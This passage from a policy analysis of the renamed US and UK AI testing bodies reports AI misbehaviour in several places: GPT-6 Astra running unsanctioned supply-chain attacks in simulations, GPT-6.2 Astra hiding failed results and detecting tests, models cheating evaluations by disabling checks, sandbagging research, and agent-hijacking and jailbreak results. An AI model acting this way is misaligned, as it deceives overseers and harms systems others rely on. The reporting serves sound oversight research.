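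Some officials left the campaign against foreign regulation out of their accounts of the center's work. On 10 June, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, briefed an advisory committee with slides that mention the center's role as industry's contact and its continued place inside NIST, but not the campaign (NIST, 2025). Congressional staff also omitted it when they summarized Lutnick's instructions in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), though they kept the goal of dominating international standards. The campaign is still listed on the center's website.

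### "These standards" and "our national security standards"

Lutnick used the word "standards" in two conflicting ways. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that the center would ensure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He also put the word in the center's new name.

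The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao called this language "somewhat contradictory" in a commentary listed by the Harvard Kennedy School. He still took the announcement as confirmation that the administration was committed to AI standards but had shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" (Carvao, 2025).

The contradiction disappears if "these standards" means rules that Lutnick thought the Biden administration had imposed for political reasons, and "our" standards means technical ones that companies would adopt voluntarily. This reading fits the first task, which concerns voluntary standards. But the center cannot *ensure* that anything stays secure if companies are free to ignore the standards, and Lutnick gave it no new powers to do so.

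Lutnick's attack on past practice also misdescribes the center, which had never regulated or censored anyone. He had praised NIST, and its AI work in particular, at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025). He was probably attacking the previous administration's approach to technology as a whole, since he kept the testing program for which the center was best known.

### Continued mission or new priorities

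Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the center to have more resources and authority, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie). Carson pointed to the tasks on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He thought they showed the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand".

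A month later Carvao (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the renaming as "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He thought the government had moved from a vision of AI governance that emphasized long-term risk reduction and public accountability to a competing one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

Carson was mainly describing what the center would do, while Carvao was describing what the government wanted it for. Lutnick's statement supports both accounts. Three of the six tasks continue earlier work, including the evaluations that matter most for catastrophic misuse, which supports Carson's account. The new tasks concern rivals and foreign regulation, which supports Carvao's. Carson also had a reason to stress continuity, because a center with support in both parties could more easily get money from Congress.

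Lutnick's statement does not support Carvao's "above all." Lutnick did not rank the center's tasks or tell it to soften or withhold a finding that might hurt an American company. A more cautious reading is that he added competition to the center's job without removing its main work on risk. Whether one displaced the other depended on how the center used its staff.

### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January, titled *Winning the Race*. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS excerpted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI whose winner would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

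The plan's proposed work for the center is less one-sided than that introduction, though two of the tasks are plainly about rivalry. According to the full text, archived online by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the center would study leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It would also help the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Lutnick had asked the center to assess competitors' systems, but not to help gather intelligence on the projects behind them.

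The administration still cared about political bias in AI models. It wanted federal buyers to check that American developers' models were free of "top-down ideological bias", and it wanted the center to look for Chinese talking points in Chinese models. It also asked NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

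Much of the remaining work would reduce risk. According to the House Science Committee's summary, the center would lead evaluations of frontier models for new kinds of security vulnerability and for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, a wider range than Lutnick's examples. It would also help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. It would join defense and intelligence agencies in writing technical standards for high-security data centers. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, highlighted this task in its account of the plan (ANSI, 2025).

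The plan also returns to research relevant to loss of control. It proposes a program on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead with the center and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability means understanding how a model arrives at its outputs. The House committee explained control as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks.

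The White House justified this research mainly by its military value. Its officials wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. A researcher worried about losing control of AI would want much the same work for a different reason. But the military justification gives the government a reason to stop the research once a system is reliable enough to use, even if nobody knows how a much more capable successor would behave.

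LawAI, a legal research institute, approved of the plan's treatment of weapons risks, interpretability and standard-setting. It argued that guarding against AI-assisted weapons development should be a bipartisan priority, and expected each of the three interpretability proposals to help make frontier AI more secure.

Under the plan, the center would also help publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. Despite the plan's complaints about red tape, the White House wrote that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A voluntary test could therefore come to have legal consequences, though another agency would have to impose them.

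None of these tasks involves selling American products or fighting foreign regulation, so the plan moves the center's written mandate back toward risk. But the plan only lists "recommended policy actions". The White House could use it to tell agencies what it wanted, but not to fund them.

### From "artificial" to "super"

In an executive order published on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and it applies only as far as the law allows.

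Trump's reasons for the change concerned the technology's image. He had told the United Nations General Assembly the week before that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing that the new term reflected the technology's "limitless opportunities" and that current systems did much more than imitate human intelligence.

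The order changed the term but kept the legal definition. "Super intelligence" covers what the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which is any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and would include a program that recommends films. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in law.

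NIST acted quickly. On 30 September, its staff edited *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that is older than the new term. By 12 October, the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and a bill in Congress would change it again. Putting "Innovation" before "Standards" had no visible effect on the center's instructions.

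The center's tasks did not change. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* preserves the March 2026 version of the center's web page, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the November version. Both list the same six tasks in the same order, and the wording differs only where "SI" replaces "AI" and the new name replaces the old. NIST had made one small edit before March, replacing two references to its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". The November page still refers to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, so whoever updated the page does not seem to have reconsidered the text.

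The center continued to publish, using the new vocabulary. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. It is a central question in tests for misuse because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. NIST also lists a document from the center on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence".

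Other agencies changed their names too. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its stated mission was "decisive military superiority", but existing programs and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The center's second renaming was part of this government-wide change of terms, so it is much weaker evidence about the center's purpose than Lutnick's announcement, which came with new tasks.

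It could still make discussions of risk more confusing. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities in nearly every field. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that people could hardly control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Under the federal definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover nearly all AI software, including systems Sanders did not propose to ban.

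Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both the old and new terms on State Department and Energy Department pages. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve the new term for frontier language models that had reached or nearly reached the "high bar of super intelligence".

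## What the British institute did after it was renamed

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", but over the next 22 months its researchers took on new subjects, such as ordinary crime and AI's effects on the labor market, and bias disappeared from their list of priority risks. In November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although some critics had feared that an institute for "security" would lose interest in loss of control.

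### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute published the first full account of its plans, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May 2025. Its staff chose six areas by looking for, among other things, risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and remedies that a government body was well placed to develop.

| Area | Main source of harm | Examples of finished or planned work |
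|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI | More than 80 automated tests, plus experts probing models by hand |
| Dual-use science | People using AI | Details withheld |
| Criminal misuse | People using AI | Tests of whether models help with crimes such as embezzlement |
| Autonomous systems | Mainly the AI itself | 50 tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet |
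| Human influence | Both | Experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional bonds with chatbots |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use, often with no attacker | Tracking overreliance on AI, changes in the labor market and unstable interactions between AI agents |

Three of the six areas are about misuse. Only one, autonomous systems, is mainly about AI acting against human intentions, but the institute listed more planned research on it than on any other area it described. Its researchers wanted to know whether a model could secretly weaken the security of its developer's code, whether AI agents could coordinate without people noticing, and how inclined models were to preserve themselves or get around controls.

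The institute was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model being tested hides what it can or would do. Its developer might then see no need for stronger safeguards. The institute planned to study three cases: a model that misbehaves so rarely that a small set of tests misses it, one that waits to misbehave until a date when testing should be over, and one that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Any of these would also make the institute's tests for cyberattacks and weapons less reliable, so it would have reason to study them even if it cared only about misuse.

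The institute's research on solutions focuses more on loss of control. It covers safeguards against misuse, alignment, and control, which here means preventing harm from AI systems even if they do not behave as intended. For its work on safeguards, the institute's staff attacked early versions of Anthropic's filters, for example, and published AgentHarm, a set of tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited. They found that leading models carried out malicious tasks surprisingly readily, even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards. Alignment and control together are one of the three priorities in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology industry's trade body.

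The day after the agenda came out, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote in a post that no known technical remedy would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. The team planned to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and look for gaps in them. Specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science could then work on many of those gaps as well-defined problems.

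The agenda opens with the government's hopes for economic growth, but none of its six areas involves promoting British companies or measuring Britain against its rivals. It also shows the institute following through on two of Kyle's commitments, with the Home Office helping on crime research and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner. Work on child sexual abuse images, which Kyle had stressed in Munich, was less advanced, and the institute called it an "emerging area" that it was exploring.

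### Paying outsiders to work on alignment

The institute also funds outside research on alignment and control through a grant program called the Alignment Project. Applicants must address one of two questions from the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and the second is how to design systems that do not try. The institute had closed applications by early 2026 and expected to reopen them that summer.

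The AI Security Institute says on its *About* page that its grants for research on solutions total more than £15 million. It describes itself as "mobilizing" this money, which suggests that some of it comes from other funders. The sum is small for the AI industry, but this is the clearest case of the renamed institute spending money on a danger that can arise without a human attacker. The institute describes the dangerous actions as risks to "our collective security", so officials could justify the program without the word "safety".

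### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of testing and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 but had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence among the report's subjects.

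The law firm CMS summarized the main measurements. Models succeeded at 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. In biology they scored above a baseline set by people with PhDs, and they were catching up quickly in chemistry. The science questions covered general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques.

Answering such questions does not show that a model can help a novice make something dangerous. The government acknowledged this kind of limit in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), saying the results came from "controlled tests, not real-world use".

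The tests can also underestimate a model. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model can use on a task, and UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed which tasks models could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A published success rate therefore depends partly on the cap the testers chose.

Progress sped up after the report. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Over a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the eight-month rate and by about 5.3 at a five-month rate. The institute added that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

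### What the 2026 tests found

The institute published some unflattering findings about American models in 2026. One came from a test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, before its public release. Earlier that year, AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity test had attacked real computer systems, and the institute wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar. It used other language models to simulate everything around GPT-6 Astra, so that no real systems were at risk, and turned off the filters meant to block such behavior.

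Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software others rely on, in 29.2% of the institute's simulations. The model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

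The filters were off and the institute had chosen scenarios that might tempt the model, so the 29.2% figure does not show how often the public version would misbehave. The comparison with the two older models is more informative. The test also directly examined whether an AI system would act against human intentions, since no user had asked for the attacks.

The second major test measured capability. On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built as a realistic target. Security reviewers had checked the design, and nobody had deliberately added a way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, all with their cyber safeguards turned off.

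The institute reported that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network for practicing cyberattacks and defense that it called its "hardest cyber range to date". The models had found and exploited a route into a network that its designers had tried to close off completely. The institute cautioned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use.

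OpenAI had published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, on 17 November. It includes a section on the evaluations OpenAI used to judge whether the model's cyber capabilities had reached the level it calls "Critical". The institute published its account of the network test two weeks later, though OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, since the institute normally shares results with developers.

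Kyle had also promised to test models wherever they came from. In 2026 UK AISI compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The result matters for safety because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or reliably keep safeguards on it. It could also interest people tracking how far China is behind, but the institute gave Chinese and American models the same kind of test and published unwelcome findings about both.

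The institute's access to new American models was fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, until American authorities had tested them. Citing Politico, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies". Kelly also noted that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model that month. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

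The Trump administration reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a report in the *Telegraph*. American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. But the episode showed that a voluntary arrangement between Britain and a company also depends on the American government, and that British ministers had no legal power to require early access.

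### Bias disappeared, but other social harms did not

None of the six areas in the 2025 agenda covers bias or discrimination, although ministers had listed both among the early tests in 2023. The nearest item is a planned study of whether AI can deceive some groups of people more easily than others, which concerns manipulation rather than unfair treatment. Privacy has no area of its own either, but the same study looks at whether a model can trick users into revealing personal information.

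Psychological harm and manipulation, which Kyle's February documents also left out, came back under "human influence". The AI Security Institute planned to study the one-sided emotional bonds that some people form with chatbots, which it calls para-social relationships, because they can leave users open to manipulation. It also wanted to know whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Its earlier survey of more than 1,000 people found that most British respondents thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

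The work on persuasion also continued and led to a large study in the journal *Science*, which UK AISI features on its website. Research on influence was easier to defend as security work than research on bias, because a foreign government or a fraudster could exploit a persuasive chatbot. The institute gave another reason for its experiments on deception, saying that an AI system would probably need to deceive people to escape human control.

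The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to track overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and threats to economic stability from changes in the labor market. Michelle Donelan had warned about the labor market threat in 2023, but the institute's test plans did not include it then. The renamed institute therefore had a wider agenda on jobs than it had started with.

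The new agenda no longer covers fairness, meaning whether AI's benefits and harms fall unequally. It does cover whether AI could destabilize society or weaken people's ability to make their own decisions. The omission matches the February 2025 edits to the institute's website, which removed the phrase "unequal outcomes". Critics such as Michael Birtwistle were right that the institute would drop bias, but the fear that all research on social harm would end proved mistaken.

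### Testing without regulation

By October 2026, calls for regulation were growing, and Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for Parliament's *The House* magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they built more powerful systems, but described it as "treading a delicate path".

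The argument for leaving the institute unchanged is that companies show its staff models early because they trust them, and might share less with a body that could block a release. Officials would then know less about the dangers they were supposed to regulate. The institute's record gives this argument some support, since OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release and the institute then published findings that were bad for the company.

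The September dispute is the best argument for a legal duty to submit models. If a company can withhold a model when another government asks it to, British officials may lose access when they most need it. A legal duty would not fully solve this, because an American developer could delay its British launch or comply with the US government's request anyway, but it would at least give the company something to lose by refusing. Kyle said in February 2025 that he would introduce such a duty, but Britain still relied on voluntary access in late 2026.

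Parliament could also introduce regulation without making the institute a regulator. Another body could enforce the rules while the institute's scientists tested and advised, but companies would then know that anything they showed the scientists might be used against them.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, published the four-page letter the next day. He also read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

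Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. They told Burnham that companies were already using AI to develop their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up progress. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes two of their examples. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares.

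The directors also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. They argued that as AI took over more of the research, development could accelerate while people became less able to monitor it. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they described themselves as "highly uncertain".

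Some of their evidence came from the institute's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The second figure is surprising because more information should make violations easier to spot. Both figures are discouraging for developers who hope to use AI to supervise other AI.

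In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested. This does not prove that the suspicion changed its behavior, but one of the conditions for the sandbagging described in the 2025 agenda now existed in a leading commercial model. Evaluators therefore had less reason to be confident that good behavior in a test would continue outside it.

The passages that Burnham read out contain a diagnosis but no request for a law, a pause or new powers. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), records the prime minister's own requests, which he set out as four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this, pointing out that Anthropic had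 recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him that intervention was needed, but he reported no commitment from any company.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's plans. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of major economies that Britain would lead in 2027. The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December, and other countries could draw on its expertise. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. The bill he promised to pass covers the cyber defenses of essential services, data centers and IT providers, but would not require developers to submit models for testing.

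The letter is good evidence that the institute still cared about loss of control and that a prime minister would listen. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He also told MPs that he had begun hearing comments from various quarters and had recently talked to the leading companies himself, so the institute was not solely responsible for his response. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI had assisted, had also made the subject more urgent.

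### What publication leaves out

The institute publishes only some of its work. In its 2025 agenda, it withheld some of its methods and goals because of "the sensitivity of our work" and gave no details on dual-use science, where the worst misuse might occur. By October 2026 it was publishing more about biology. A study on its blog found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Such studies reveal little about what staff tell ministers or companies in private. Advice to a developer about a fault might never become public, whether the developer fixed the fault before launch or ignored the advice.

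Abandoned projects are even harder to identify, because an agenda lists only what researchers intend to do. Bias may have disappeared from the agenda because managers ended work that was under way, which would be the larger loss, or because the institute had never done much of it and stopped promising more.

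## What the American center tested and published

Since Howard Lutnick gave the US center a set of tasks in June 2025, it has published detailed tests of Chinese models and guidance on how to test AI. NIST's public list of the center's publications contains no report devoted to the dangers of an American model. In June 2026 the White House told the center to stop publishing assessments of models. The center published three more after that, all of Chinese models.

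### Counting the publications

The sixteen newest entries on NIST's list appear to date from after the renaming. One way to sort them is by the main subject of each title or opening sentence, with each entry in only one category. A test of a named model then counts under the country of the model's developer, even if the center also gives other models' scores for comparison. Two entries announce agreements with other organizations and need their own category.

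| Subject | Entries on the list | With five missing items added | What the entries cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 5 | 6 | Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI |
| American models | 1 | 1 | The center's work with American developers |
| Measurement methods | 5 | 8 | Statistics, monitoring after release, measuring uplift |
| Agent security | 2 | 3 | Standards for AI agents, and attacks on them |
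| Incident response | 1 | 1 | Preparing for incidents in training and evaluation |
| Agreements | 2 | 2 | A non-profit, and the agency that buys for the government |
| Total | 16 | 21 | |

The list has five items on Chinese models and five on measurement methods. It omits an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, the draft guide in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and three of the four posts that had appeared on the CAISI research blog by June 2026. With these added, there are eight items on methods and six on Chinese models.

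The count also depends heavily on how NIST's staff label each page. For example, the reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 appear on the center's list but not on NIST's wider list of AI news. The summary of one entry is cut off before the subject appears. That entry is probably the request for information on agent security to which Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) responded in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, and the table counts it as agent security. The count also gives a short notice the same weight as a 21-page report.

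A more serious limitation is that the table includes only work the center published. If the center tests an American model before release and reports only to the developer, that test does not appear in it.

### Work on methods

Most of the guidance on methods would help anyone test a model from any country. In one document the center's staff argue that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. In another, which NIST dates to 6 March 2026, they describe how hard it is to monitor AI systems already in use.

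The center's researchers also used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Some models had looked up the answers to hacking challenges online. Others had passed coding tests by disabling the checks on their work. In at least 4.8% of the records for one set of hacking tasks, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The figures for the other benchmarks were 0.3% or lower.

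Hamin and Edelman worried mainly that cheating would make scores misleading. But a model that reaches its goal in a way its designers did not intend is also a small example of what people fear about loss of control. Although Lutnick had left "system autonomy" out of the center's tasks, its staff could study this behavior as a measurement problem.

Work on AI incidents grew out of the Action Plan. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described the problem as how to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems fail. Cihon worked at the center and Raunak elsewhere in NIST. The center's guide to incident readiness followed in the autumn.

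NIST's managers described the center's priorities in more commercial terms. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities could come under "secure deployment", but the slide does not include it. Lutnick had not listed the spread of AI at home among the center's six tasks. The slide shows how managers wanted to present the center, but it is a poor guide to how staff spend their time.

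### DeepSeek, September 2025

The center published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The center used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

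The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. NIST put the lead in software engineering and cyber tasks at more than 20%. The lead varied widely by subject in the scores CAISI published for the same models that December. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%.

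The center found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's models and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks, although DeepSeek's models had become popular partly because they were cheap.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The center tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make it abandon its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the center used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

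The center also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Staff produce such figures by asking a model a set of questions and calculating the average percentage of party talking points that its answers support.

A ratio of four does not show how often either group did this. The December evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative because the center broke down the scores by language. The center used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi's answers supported about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company using the model in English would therefore see much less of this bias than a Chinese-speaking user. The test covers only Chinese positions, so it cannot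 show whether American models favor the US government's positions.

Much of the evaluation was fair. The center applied the same tests to American and Chinese models, and anyone building an agent on DeepSeek needed to know how easily an attacker could hijack it. Many people were building such agents, as downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick, however, used the results to promote American products, saying in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center had tested three models from one developer, which is too little evidence for a claim about foreign AI in general.

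The choice of comparison also favored the American side. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, available only through the developer or its partners. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs open weights, so its American option in this group was gpt-oss. In the center's December table, V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber benchmarks. NIST's press release compares DeepSeek with the best American model and does not mention this result.

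### How far behind

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) dropped the triumphant tone and gave a number: V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

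pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The center estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

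DeepSeek had reported that V4 was about as capable as American models only two months old. The center thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement came from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not used, including two with unpublished questions. On PortBench, which the center built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping questions secret prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check the center's work. The center reduced the risk of bias by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results.

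The center found that China's V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center would have had little reason to publish this if its only aim were to sell American products.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is similarly balanced. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It matched an American model released six months earlier in overall ability, and one released four months earlier in hacking ability. The hacking figure agrees with the estimate of four to seven months in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so CAISI does not seem to have exaggerated the American lead.

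GLM-5.2 also did better on security than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks the center tried worked on it. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the center treated these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

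Although it is about a Chinese model, the GLM-5.2 assessment contains some of the center's most revealing published figures on American models. To measure the American models' full ability, the center had the developers' outer layer of safeguards turned off. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 57% of the possible steps, and GLM-5.2 completed 21%. The center stated that the strongest closed American models were much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

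### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out, the American and British bodies jointly published a test of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, so defenders had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

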